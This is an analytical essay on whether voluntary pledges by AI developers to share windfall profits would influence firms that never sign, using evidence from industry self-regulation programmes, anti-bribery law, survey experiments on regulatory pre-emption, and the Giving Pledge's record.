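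The programme also had no outside certification before 2002. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. A sharing pledge could include such checks, which would make signers more likely to pay. But a reluctant firm might then prefer not to sign, because it could no longer easily avoid paying once it had.

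### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

An American programme for electricity companies suggests that symbolic adoption grows as a pledge spreads. Under the Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000, companies agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The industry hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary. Each company set its own commitment and could leave without penalty.

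In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied 132 large utilities, of which 62 joined a voluntary agreement in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. They first estimated how likely each company was to join early, join late or stay out, based on factors such as its size, political pressure in its state and its past spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether those probabilities were associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity, after accounting for differences such as the share of power from fossil fuels.

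As a group, participants did not cut emissions significantly more than outsiders. Only the early joiners did. The late joiners had also spent less on air-pollution controls before joining than companies that never joined.

In the Climate Challenge, the late joiners were the companies that changed little. This is a problem for the theory of norm cascades, in which late adopters are the main success. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the late joiners felt less pressure to perform. By late 1996 the government had announced that participants' commitments amounted to almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. A company that joined after that could assume that nobody would miss its contribution.

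Companies that didn't sign did face some pressure. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit, put the utility Virginia Power on its list of the country's worst polluters, partly for failing to join. But such a company could answer much of the criticism by signing, without burning any less coal. If critics also judge AI companies by whether they have signed a pledge, the easiest response for one that hasn't will be to sign the weakest pledge available.

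Defenders of pledges can point out that early joiners cut emissions more than outsiders did, although nobody could penalise them for failing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho think these companies acted partly because they wanted competitors to follow, and their claim to leadership would not have been credible without real cuts. That gives the first signers of a sharing pledge a reason to keep it, but the same reason does not apply to firms that sign later or never sign.

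### Two readings of the same result

In both programmes, signers as a group did no better than outsiders. This could mean that the pledge did nothing, as sceptics conclude, or that it improved outsiders' performance as much as signers'.

Suppose signers and outsiders both cut their pollution by 20%. The difference between them is zero, whether or not the programme had any effect. If both would have cut 20% anyway, the programme achieved nothing. If both would have cut only 5%, the programme caused three-quarters of the reduction, much of it at firms that never joined.

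In *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, Lyon and Maxwell (2007) discuss programmes in which governments offer firms publicity and technical help. Useful information spreads to firms that didn't join, so after the early years even a successful programme may show no difference between the two groups. Simmons similarly argues that studies that test the effect of ratification may underestimate a treaty's effect, because countries that never ratified it can also adopt its norms.

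Responsible Care fits the second reading surprisingly well. King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the programme began, and found that the annual rate of decline rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. One interpretation they offer is that the programme helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to the firms outside it.

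If so, the programme did what supporters of sharing pledges hope for, but without improving its own members. But chemical firms were also under other pressure to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that the Clean Air Act required plants to match the best pollution controls in their category, whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox had no comparison group of chemical firms that the programme could not have affected, so they could not tell how much non-members would have improved without it.

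*Evaluating Voluntary Measures with Treatment Spillovers* examines an American government partnership, begun in 2001, that encouraged power plants to sell their coal ash for reuse in products such as concrete. It compares 127 plants whose owners joined at the start with 177 whose owners did not. Reuse rose in both groups after the partnership began, with no significant difference between them.

Among plants that had not joined, those in states where many ash buyers and other organisations interested in reuse had joined increased the share of ash they reused by about 14 percentage points by 2003 to 2005. In states with few such partners, the share hardly changed. The first reading can't easily explain that pattern, although the two sets of states may have differed in other ways. Ash reuse is also an easier case than profit sharing, because plants can earn money by selling their ash.

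To tell whether an AI pledge influenced firms that never signed it, researchers would need to know what those firms gave before and after the pledge. They would also need to compare non-signers with different degrees of exposure to the signers. A developer that recruits from the same laboratories and sells to the same customers as the signers is highly exposed, while one with a protected home market is much less so. If the more exposed firms start giving and the others don't, the pledge has probably had some influence. If both groups start at the same time, a common cause such as fear of taxation is more likely.

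### What it costs to refuse

Even if a pledge does put pressure on outsiders, that pressure has to outweigh the money they make by ignoring it. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment for breaking a treaty works only if the violator loses at least as much as it gained. In their model, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100% without an agreement. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can support a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts make cheating too profitable.

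An outsider to a sharing pledge has broken no promise, but it faces a similar calculation. If it cares only about money, it will share when

*q × L > s × P*

The firm shares only if the expected loss from disapproval, *qL*, is greater than the cost of sharing, *sP*. Here *q* is the chance that customers, staff, investors or officials act on their disapproval, *L* is what the firm loses if they do, *s* is the share of profits due under the norm, and *P* is the firm's annual profit.

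The table works this out for two firms. The figures are only an illustration, and they round world output to $100 trillion a year.

| | Ordinary profit | Profit of 1% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit (*P*) | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Cost of sharing 10% (*s × P*) | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance of a backlash (*q*) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss in a backlash (*L*) | $4 billion | $4 billion |
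| Expected loss (*q × L*) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Does the firm share? | Yes | No |

The first firm saves money by sharing. The second faces the same backlash, but sharing would cost it 50 times the expected loss from that backlash. Sharing would save it money only if a backlash would cost it more than $200 billion. Under the windfall clause's brackets, it would owe only $9 billion, but that is still more than four times the expected loss. If its profits doubled, it would owe $209 billion.

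The result assumes that a backlash would cost each firm $4 billion. If it instead took 40% of each firm's profits, the second firm would lose $400 billion. Its expected loss would be $200 billion, twice the cost of sharing, so it would share as well. The argument therefore depends on whether the loss from disapproval can grow as fast as profits.

Customers, employees and investors may be unable to hold a very large AI firm to a pledge it never signed. Customers can punish a company only if they can buy elsewhere, and a firm that earned 1% of world output would probably be selling something its rivals could not match. A boycott might hurt the customers more than the firm. Employees could leave, but the firm could outbid almost anyone for the people it wanted, and it would need fewer of them if its own systems did much of the work. Investors have the most influence over a company that needs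 to raise money, and this one could pay for its expansion out of profits.

The disapproval may also fail to single out the firms that never signed. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, rather than individual firms. In the polls that King and Lenox cite, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. If the public saw AI developers the same way, a firm that never signed would enjoy some of the goodwill that the signers had earned.

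Large firms attract more scrutiny. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that a utility among the top four sellers in its state was more likely to join the Climate Challenge early. Researchers at Penn State found that only the major polluters in a voluntary programme cut their emissions compared with non-participants, and suggested that greater public pressure was one reason. But Delmas and Montes-Sancho also found that companies with higher regulatory expenses tended to join early. A utility needs official approval to change its prices or open a plant, so it has reason to care what officials think. A dominant AI company would still need land, electricity and permits, so governments might still have some influence over it after customers and employees had lost theirs.

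### What a firm wants

The inequality assumes that a firm wants only money and shares only out of fear. King and Lenox describe another possibility from earlier research on institutions, that a code of conduct can introduce values that change a firm's preferences and routines. A founder who starts out in an industry where everyone expects winners to share may simply want to share.

This changes the arithmetic. Suppose the people in control value each dollar that goes to the public at a fraction *w* of a dollar the firm keeps. Giving away a dollar then feels like losing only 1 − *w* dollars, and the condition becomes

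*q × L > (1 − w) × s × P*

For the trillion-dollar firm in the table, *w* would have to be above 0.98, which means its owners would have to value the public's dollar almost as highly as their own. If they did, a small amount of disapproval would persuade them to share, and they would share without any pressure if they valued the public's dollar more than their own.

The best reply to the argument from scale is that a founder who believes in sharing can still hold that belief once the money arrives, whereas a fixed penalty deters less as profits grow. This explains why supporters want the norm in place early. A founder who holds most of the votes could also act on that belief when the managers of a widely owned company might feel bound to put shareholders first.

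Responsible Care gives little support to this hope. Its codes were supposed to change how chemical companies saw their duties, but after seven years members' pollution records showed no sign of such a change. However, those companies were already large and under attack when they adopted the codes, and firms in a young industry might take on new values more easily.

The founders most open to a sharing norm are also the most likely to sign a pledge, so any change in what founders want would show up mainly among signers. The norm would reach an outsider this way only if a founder came to accept it after hearing the case for signing and turning it down.

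## The case that only law reaches outsiders, and that pledges can help or hinder it

Supporters of a third view accept much of what the sceptics say. Disapproval will rarely make an unwilling firm share, especially once its profits are enormous. But a legislature can make every firm pay, including those that refused to pledge anything. On this view, a pledge matters mainly because it can make such a law more or less likely.

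A tax avoids the problem of scale because it grows with profits. Under a 10% tax, a firm that earns $10 billion owes $1 billion and one that earns $1 trillion owes $100 billion, whether or not customers or employees care. But somebody has to get the law passed first, and a firm can still move profits abroad or fight the tax in court.

A voluntary pledge can make it easier or harder to pass a law that binds firms that never signed. Through codification, lawmakers turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, which can then cover those outsiders. Pre-emption by pledge occurs when a voluntary promise weakens the demand for a law and so leaves outsiders uncovered.

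### How a pledge could lead to a law

A pledge can supply wording for a law. Legislators who want to tax an AI windfall have to decide how large a profit must be to count, what rate to charge, and how to treat earnings that a company moves to a subsidiary. Proposals for the windfall clause already include answers to these questions, which legislators could use in a bill.

Signers can also show that the practice is workable. If several developers have given away a tenth of their profits for some years and still attract investors, their competitors will find it harder to argue that a legal duty to do the same would ruin the industry. This only helps if the signers have paid, because a promise that nobody has yet had to keep gives legislators wording to use but no evidence of how it works in practice, however many firms have signed it.

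The signers may then want the law. Suppose two developers each earn $100 billion a year and only one has pledged 10% of that. The signer has $10 billion less than its rival to spend on computing power and staff. A law that required 10% from everyone, and counted what the signer already gives, would cost the rival $10 billion and the signer nothing more. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite research suggesting that some firms go beyond their legal duties in the hope of triggering tougher rules that raise their rivals' costs.

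Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, describe a similar sequence in environmental policy. Some firms move first to gain a competitive advantage, and the government then sets a minimum standard, mainly to deal with the laggards. Several American states and the European Union have already done something similar with AI developers' safety policies, writing parts of them into law.

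But the signer in the example could also catch up with its rival by stopping its payments. If its pledge is only a statement of intent, dropping it is quicker and cheaper than lobbying for a law, but if the pledge is a binding contract, lobbying may be its best option. So a signer that can't easily leave its pledge has a much stronger reason to want outsiders bound.

Signers may also fear that a law would add to their burden. Dana and Nadler cite research in which regulators demand more from firms that have shown they will do more. A developer that expected to pay both its pledge and a new tax would have good reason to oppose the tax.

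### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the OECD convention

The rules against bribing foreign officials show how the wish to bind competitors can spread a legal duty across borders. In the mid-1970s, investigations after the Watergate scandal uncovered secret company funds for political payments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, encouraged companies to come forward, and more than 400 admitted questionable or illegal payments totaling well over $300 million. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid officials abroad, and its payments in Japan led to the arrest of a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka.

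Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. No other country had such a law. The International Chamber of Commerce issued a voluntary code against bribery the same year, but companies elsewhere could ignore it, and in Germany and several other countries they could deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

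American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors that could still pay bribes. In 1988 Congress softened parts of the act and asked the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In December 1997, 33 countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which required each to make foreign bribery a crime in its own law.

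Firms that had never promised to stop paying bribes now faced prosecution at home and sometimes in the United States. In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens agreed to pay American authorities $800 million. The American act applied to Siemens because the company's shares traded in New York. A country with a large enough market can therefore bind some foreign firms without waiting for their governments. That would matter if the developer that earned a windfall were based abroad.

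However, this history began with a law, not a pledge. To compete on equal terms again, American companies had to get Congress to weaken the act or get other governments to copy it, and they pressed for both. Companies that sign a revocable AI pledge could quietly abandon it instead. The case supports the claim that firms already under a burden will help impose it on others, provided they can't escape it themselves.

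It also shows that this can take a long time and that the result may be incomplete. Twenty years passed between the act and the convention, and China and India have never joined. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American act on the grounds that it put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, a complaint that had earlier helped to spread the rule. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines.

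### How a modest pledge could prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) give the best-known account of pre-emption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. They argue that citizens who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, and will do so only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the effort and expense. Firms can pre-empt the law by volunteering part of what it would demand, because the remaining improvement is then too small to be worth a campaign.

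Here the firms keep citizens out of politics by making them better off, whereas a company normally keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less rewarding. Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership in conservation groups.

A simplified version for AI profits shows how the calculation works. Citizens campaign for a sharing law if

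*k × (T − V) > C*

where *k* is the chance that the campaign succeeds, *T* is what the public would receive each year under the law, *V* is what firms already give voluntarily, and *C* is the cost of the campaign, spread over the years in which the law would apply.

Suppose the law would raise $5 billion a year, and a campaign for it would cost $1.5 billion and have a 50% chance of success. If firms give nothing, the expected gain is $2.5 billion and the campaign goes ahead. If they volunteer $2 billion, the campaign can add at most $3 billion, so its expected gain falls to $1.5 billion. That no longer exceeds the cost, so the citizens don't campaign. The firms pay $2 billion instead of an expected $2.5 billion, and they save whatever they would have spent fighting the law.

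In this example, the public gains too. It receives $2 billion without a campaign, whereas campaigning against firms that gave nothing would have brought it an expected $1 billion after costs. So pre-emption can be good for the public as a whole. But if four developers put up the $2 billion and a fifth refuses, the fifth escapes both the pledge and the law, because the other four have paid to prevent legislation.

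The result also changes with the size of the profits. If the same law would raise $100 billion a year, firms would have to volunteer $97 billion to make the campaign pointless. The law's expected cost to them would be $50 billion, so they would do better to fight it. A modest pledge can therefore hold off a law only while the law would raise modest sums, as is the case before a windfall.

Waiting to campaign later may not work, because a firm with a trillion dollars in profits might have far more political influence than it has now. If the chance of success fell from 50% to 1%, the expected gain from the campaign would be only $1 billion, and citizens would not campaign even if the firm gave nothing. A small pledge could therefore remove the pressure for a law during the years when one could still pass.

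Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add time and boycotts to the analysis. In their model, when no regulator is active, activists use boycotts to make a firm regulate itself, and the option of self-regulation helps them and hurts the firm. When a regulator is active, the option instead benefits the firm at the activists' expense. The firm restrains itself to pre-empt public rules, while activists start and continue boycotts to make those rules more likely. The option also saves administrative costs but leads to delays. For AI wealth, the delays could outweigh the savings, for the reason just given.

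The firms do have legislation to pre-empt. One bill would take half the equity of AI companies, and a survey of 1,690 American adults by Verasight (2026) found majority support for a proposal to transfer AI company stock.

### Whether voluntary measures reduce support for regulation

The theory assumes that people want a law less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. The experiments examined responses to companies' voluntary environmental programmes, covering issues such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter laws. Including activists and officials strengthens the evidence, since they have more influence than ordinary voters over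 which bills advance.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, leaving no outsiders. A sharing pledge with conspicuous holdouts should therefore weaken demand for a law less, and the holdouts may even be an argument for one. The risk is greater if every leading developer signs, interest in a law fades, and a new company that has signed nothing then overtakes them all.

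Later studies differ on the size of the effect and even its direction. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people in samples designed to represent the American population. They used real company pledges and laws under debate at the time.

In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for laws requiring refundable deposits on bottles. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but this did not help the company persuade people to support or oppose the laws.

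For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which opinion should be easy to move, using neonicotinoids, the bee-harming insecticides on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts to reduce them became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. There were signs of two opposing influences. These participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support for it, but they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less.

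Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect across the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. If this is the true size of the effect, a pledge could stop a law through public opinion alone only if the public were very closely divided.

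Other experiments have found clearer signs of pre-emption. Amengual and Bartley (2022), in *Global Markets, Corporate Assurances, and the Legitimacy of State Intervention*, studied labour abuses and environmental damage in the supply chains of products sold in the United States. They built thousands of short scenarios by randomly combining a product, a problem, a statement from campaigners and a statement from companies, and showed them to 4,489 American adults. When companies promised reform, participants thought state intervention was less important. The effect held across political divides, whether or not the promise was credible.

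But the effect depended on what the companies said. According to *Exploitation, Corporate Responsibility, or State Regulation?* (2022), a summary from the American Sociological Association, assurances that companies were making relevant reforms reduced support for intervention, but messages about ethics, charity and community did not. A promise to donate part of an AI windfall resembles charity, so it might do little to weaken demand for a tax. A promise presented as the solution to job losses, with payments to the people affected, would be closer to an assurance of reform.

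*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of 1,564 people in Switzerland about rules for Swiss firms' conduct in other countries, the subject of a national referendum. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially, which conflicts with Amengual and Bartley's finding in the United States. If the Swiss result applies to AI, a strong pledge with outside checks is more likely than an empty one to hold off a law. It would also bring in more money from the signers, so the people most at risk of losing out would be those who depend on money from a firm that emerges later and doesn't sign.

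*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested, on 2,112 Swiss adults, whether critics can revive demand for a law by exposing an empty pledge. Some participants read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read that retailers were cutting plastic waste or that car importers were selling cleaner cars, and some of these then read an accusation that the companies were greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record. The accusation made people think less of the voluntary measures but only modestly changed which policies they supported. People on the political right, whose earlier views clashed most with the accusation, were more likely to respond by supporting regulation.

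Dana and Nadler found that when companies announced new practices, public support for a law requiring those practices could rise, and that the effect depended on people's politics. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements in their information campaigns. A sharing law might gain support in the same way if developers that already share publicly endorsed it.

All these experiments measure what people think just after reading a short text. None follows a bill through a legislature, where, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a company's good works might make its lobbyists more credible or persuade activists to put pressure on companies instead of seeking laws. It is therefore too early to dismiss the whole theory, but the results suggest that if pledges prevent laws, they do so more through lobbyists, activists and officials than through public opinion.

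The public is also already wary of leaving AI to the companies. In a poll described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, American voters preferred mandatory to voluntary review of AI models by 65% to 22%. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9.1% thought the rules that AI companies propose are primarily designed to protect the public. Those questions concern safety, and people may feel less strongly about AI at work. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found a slight preference for government authority over self-regulation by companies. For AI in the workplace, the use closest to the worries behind sharing pledges, respondents had no clear preference.

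### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on five questions, and on some of them the difference is one of degree.

| Question | Pledges spread | Pledges stop at signers | Only law reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms copy a pledge when nobody compels them? | Yes, once enough firms, or the right ones, have signed | Mainly firms that would have shared anyway | Some do, but probably not the firm with the windfall |
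| Do the firms that adopt it comply? | Mostly, as sharing becomes normal | Early adopters may; later ones often adopt it only in words | Reliably only if a court or tax authority can make them |
| Does pressure pass from one firm to another? | Yes, through staff, customers and reputation | Weakly, and a firm can relieve it by signing something undemanding | Mostly when signers lobby to bind their rivals |
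| Does a law follow? | Often, once the norm has spread | A pledge makes little difference | A pledge can bring a law closer or hold it off |
| Does sharing survive when it becomes costly? | Yes, if founders have come to believe in it | No | Only if the law is already in force and holds |

The best evidence that pledges spread would be a firm that never signed but began to share at real cost to itself, on terms like the signers', in a country where no sharing law was expected. The last condition rules out firms that give only to avoid a tax. Several such firms would be much stronger evidence than one, since a single founder might simply be generous.

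The sceptics' case would be stronger if firms gave no more after signing than before, or if late signers chose easier terms and gave less. It would be stronger still if the outsiders most exposed to the signers gave no more than other outsiders. A pledge that kept growing while total giving stayed flat would also fit their view very well.

If outsiders started paying only when a law took effect, that would support the view that law is decisive. To show that the pledge had helped the law pass, researchers would need to find the pledge's terms in the bill or evidence that its signers had lobbied for the bill. Evidence that a pledge had pre-empted a law would include legislators citing the pledge when they dropped a bill, or company documents describing the pledge as a way to avoid legislation. If sharing laws passed just as often in industries without pledges, law might still be the only thing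 that reaches outsiders, but the pledges would have made no difference to whether those laws passed.

The record of AI companies doesn't yet show whether sharing continues when it becomes expensive. Billionaires are a better test, because many have become several times richer since they were first asked to give away half their money.

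## The Giving Pledge as a test of whether a promise to share recruits the unwilling

Very rich people who sign the Giving Pledge promise more than half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett launched it in 2010, and 40 American individuals and couples had signed by that August. The founders also hoped to influence people who didn't sign. "You hope to establish a new norm," Buffett said on television that May, as Schleifer (2026) recounts in the New York Times article *The Billionaire Backlash Against a Philanthropic Dream*. No older pledge is as close to a promise to share an AI fortune. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all signed it, so it already covers part of what they personally earn from AI.

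### How the founders recruit

The campaign began with a private dinner in New York in 2009. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving?* (2019) reports that the guests, worth about $130 billion between them, discussed how to give their money away and persuade others to do the same. The Gateses considered asking signers to give soon, give wisely and direct their money at inequities. Buffett objected that he didn't like to preach or be preached to, so the founders asked signers only for half of their wealth. Bill Gates called this a "low bar" that would encourage people to join.

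The founders then did much of the recruiting in person. Gates spent a couple of years pursuing Denny Sanford, who had made $2.6 billion from credit cards. Sanford had decided long before to give nearly all of it away, and he signed once Gates assured him that he would do the same. Gates's friends also recruited people. The venture capitalist Ron Conway was among those who urged Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, to sign in 2019.

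A new signer agrees to a press release and usually writes a public letter about the commitment. The organisers invite signers to an annual gathering at a luxury resort and to sessions on subjects such as criminal justice. Nobody can sue a signer who doesn't pay, and the organisers don't track what signers give. The letters and gatherings may help hold signers to their word, but only approaching people personally puts direct pressure on those who haven't signed.

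Many early signatories needed little persuading. Michael Bloomberg, Ted Turner, David Rockefeller, and Eli and Edythe Broad had already given away vast sums. The stock market listing of eBay in 1998 made Pierre Omidyar, one of its founders, very rich, and he and his wife Pam soon announced that they would give most of their wealth away. These signatures fit the sceptics' suspicion that pledges mostly attract people who would have shared anyway.

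### A longer list and a flat share

The list reached 57 names by the end of 2010. The Brookings Institution counted 127 in May 2014, and Lorenzetti (2016), in *17 More Billionaires Join Buffett and Gates' Giving Pledge This Year*, counted 154 two years later. The list had 204 names by May 2019 and 256 by July 2025. It grew by about 21 names a year from the end of 2010 to May 2014, but by only about 8 a year after May 2019. Angelo (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* that just 4 people joined in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

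*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study for the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, compares the number of American signers with the number of American billionaires. The 57 Americans who signed in 2010 equalled about 14% of the country's 404 billionaires. Fifteen years later, 110 American signers were billionaires, or about 13% of 876.

The number of signatories can rise without a cascade if the number of billionaires grows. Suppose one billionaire in seven would sign such a pledge, and nobody influences anybody else. About 58 will sign in a country with 404 billionaires, and about 125 will sign when it has 876. The list more than doubles, but the share who sign stays flat. In a cascade, where signatures prompt further signatures, people who have recently become rich should join at a higher rate than their predecessors did.

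The comparison is slightly unfair to the pledge because the 2010 figure includes signers with less than a billion dollars, while the 2025 figure leaves them out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Pledge Myths Debunked* (2019), which also gives figures for 2019, reports that Forbes judged 11 of the first 40 signers not to be billionaires. Counting only billionaires throughout changes the result.

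| | 2010 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers worldwide | 57 | 204 | 256 |
| American signers worth at least $1 billion | At most 46 | 96 | 110 |
| Share of American billionaires | At most 11% | Under 17% | 13% |

By this count, the share probably rose during the first decade and then fell. The founders won over some billionaires who had held out at first. But the share never came near the third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose as a tipping point, or the quarter that was enough to tip Centola and colleagues' laboratory groups.

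The pledge had good conditions for a cascade. Its founders were among the richest and most admired people in the world, and President Obama received them at the White House. In the first year, 42 of the 400 richest Americans signed. Yet the pledge did not bring in the rest, which suggests that influential early adopters are not enough. In Granovetter's terms, too few of the remaining billionaires had thresholds low enough to sign once one in six had done so.

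### What signers have given

Since the organisers don't track gifts, Collins and colleagues pieced together a record from foundations' tax returns, press releases and media reports. They scored each living signer with a simple formula:

*fulfilment = G / (W + G)*

Here *G* is what the signer has given and *W* is the signer's current wealth. A score of at least 50% means the signer has kept the pledge. The former energy trader John Arnold and his wife Laura had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they scored 62%. Collins and colleagues found no other living couple or individual among the original American signers who had reached 50%.

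The average was 17.8% for the 32 original signers who were still billionaires. It excludes 11 living signers who no longer were, seven of them largely because they had given so much away, so the remaining group is weighted towards people who kept their money.

The formula also understates early giving. Suppose a signer with $10 billion gave away $5 billion in 2010, and the other $5 billion then grew by 283%, as the 32 signers' combined fortunes did over the period. The signer would now have about $19 billion and would score only 21%, despite having given away half at the start. Signers pledge half of their wealth, but the pledge sets no date for measuring that wealth. A windfall clause avoids this problem because it takes a percentage of each year's profits.

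The growth of the signers' fortunes makes the promise much harder to keep. A rise of 283% over 15 years is about 9% a year, even after their gifts. To keep their fortunes from growing, they would have had to give away roughly another 9% every year. American families with at least $500 million gave about 1.2% of their assets to charity in 2017, according to a report by the advisory firm Bridgespan cited in the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

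Living signers can still keep the promise in their wills, so signers who have died are a fairer test. Of 22 American signers who had died, Collins and colleagues found that 8 had given away at least half their wealth. One of them, Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion while he was alive. Another 13 had given less than half, though some of their estates were still unsettled, and the report doesn't account for the remaining one. The average share given was 43%. The report's wealth figures are less reliable, because it puts the combined wealth of all 22 at $43.4 billion but that of 14 of them at $59 billion.

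Buffett's death on 1 December 2026 shows how much a will can change the result. He had given away at least $66 billion in stock (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *Warren Buffett, Legendary Investor and Philanthropist, Dies at 96*). He left about $160 billion, most of which will go to a new charitable trust (Gerut (2026), *The Oracle of Omaha, Warren Buffett, passes away at 96*). The bequest should raise his score from about 29% to far above half, but his children still have to distribute the money. In July, Buffett said he wanted the distribution finished by the end of 2034, which would take more than $17 billion a year, nearly three times what he was then giving (Funk (2026), *Warren Buffett on Bill Gates' 'distasteful' friendship with Jeffrey Epstein*).

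The original signers have given an estimated $206 billion, but more than half came from the three founders. By 2024, the Gateses had given about $58 billion and Buffett about $55 billion. Buffett had set aside most of his fortune for charity in 2006, four years before the pledge existed. The total is therefore weak evidence of how much the pledge got anyone else to give.

About 80% of the $206 billion went to private foundations, mostly ones that the signers or their relatives control. A donor gets the tax relief immediately, while the foundation may take years to pass the money on. In 2023, 44 foundations that the living original signers had set up held $120 billion. The median foundation paid out 9.2% that year, well above the legal minimum of 5%.

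The pledge's organisers told Fortune (2025) that the study "paints a misleading picture" because it relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations. The data are incomplete, as Collins and colleagues admit, because many donors give privately or through funds that don't have to name them. But the fulfilment scores do include gifts to foundations. The Arnolds, for example, reached 62% mostly through gifts to their own foundation.

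Taryn Jensen, who runs the pledge, says many signers have met their commitments or are steadily working towards them. Tom Tierney, an adviser to wealthy donors who sits on the Gates Foundation's board, told Schleifer that most signers he knows intend to give most of their billions only after they die. In March 2026 Buffett still called the pledge "quite a success". French Gates said in late 2025 that some signers were giving on a massive scale, but that she wished the pledge had achieved more.

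### The campaign against the pledge

Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, has never signed and wants others to leave. He told Schleifer that he had privately encouraged around a dozen signers to withdraw, and that most of those he had spoken to regretted joining. He warned Musk that Musk's money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates, although the pledge lets each signer choose the causes.

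Armstrong is the only signer known to have left without a scandal. His letter disappeared from the pledge's website in mid-2024, and he has never explained why. Thiel congratulated him afterwards but had nothing to do with his leaving. The only people to leave before Armstrong were a handful of criminals and con men, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2025 Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, announced that he was "amending" his pledge so he could also put money into for-profit ventures. His original letter is still on the website.

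Thiel's campaign is unlikely to explain the slowdown in new signers, which began years earlier. More people also signed in 2025, the year his advice to Musk became public, than in 2024. A change in how the public treats wealthy donors is a more plausible cause. Tierney says people are now more likely to criticise a large donor than to praise one. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, another non-signer, complained in 2024 about the end of an unspoken deal in which billionaires gave money away and were admired for it.

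If they are right, this is bad news for any pledge that depends on reputation. Petrova credits praise with drawing governments into the mine ban, and the early signers of the Giving Pledge were widely praised too. John Arnold's explanation is milder. He thinks the pledge was caught in a general backlash against charitable giving, which people had come to associate with billionaires. Even on his account, a pledge can lose its appeal for reasons its organisers don't control.

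Thiel's interview also contains some evidence that the pledge puts pressure on signers. He said that quitting "feels very, very dangerous" and that signers feel "blackmailed" into staying on the list. That may be why Ellison amended his promise instead of withdrawing it. People who never signed do not face the same pressure. When the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla invited Thiel to join in the early 2010s, Thiel replied that he did not consider the signers a high-status community, and he seems to have suffered no consequences for saying so.

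### People who give without signing

The investor George Soros attended the 2009 dinner but never signed. He has committed more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984. Lake (2026) reports in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* that Forbes estimates he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett. Soros also gives through his own foundations, but Forbes estimated in 2024 that they had already distributed $21 billion.

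George Soros has given away most of his fortune without signing the Giving Pledge. The pledge did not prompt him to start, since he began giving 26 years before it existed. People can share on this scale without signing, so a list of signers is a poor guide to who shares.

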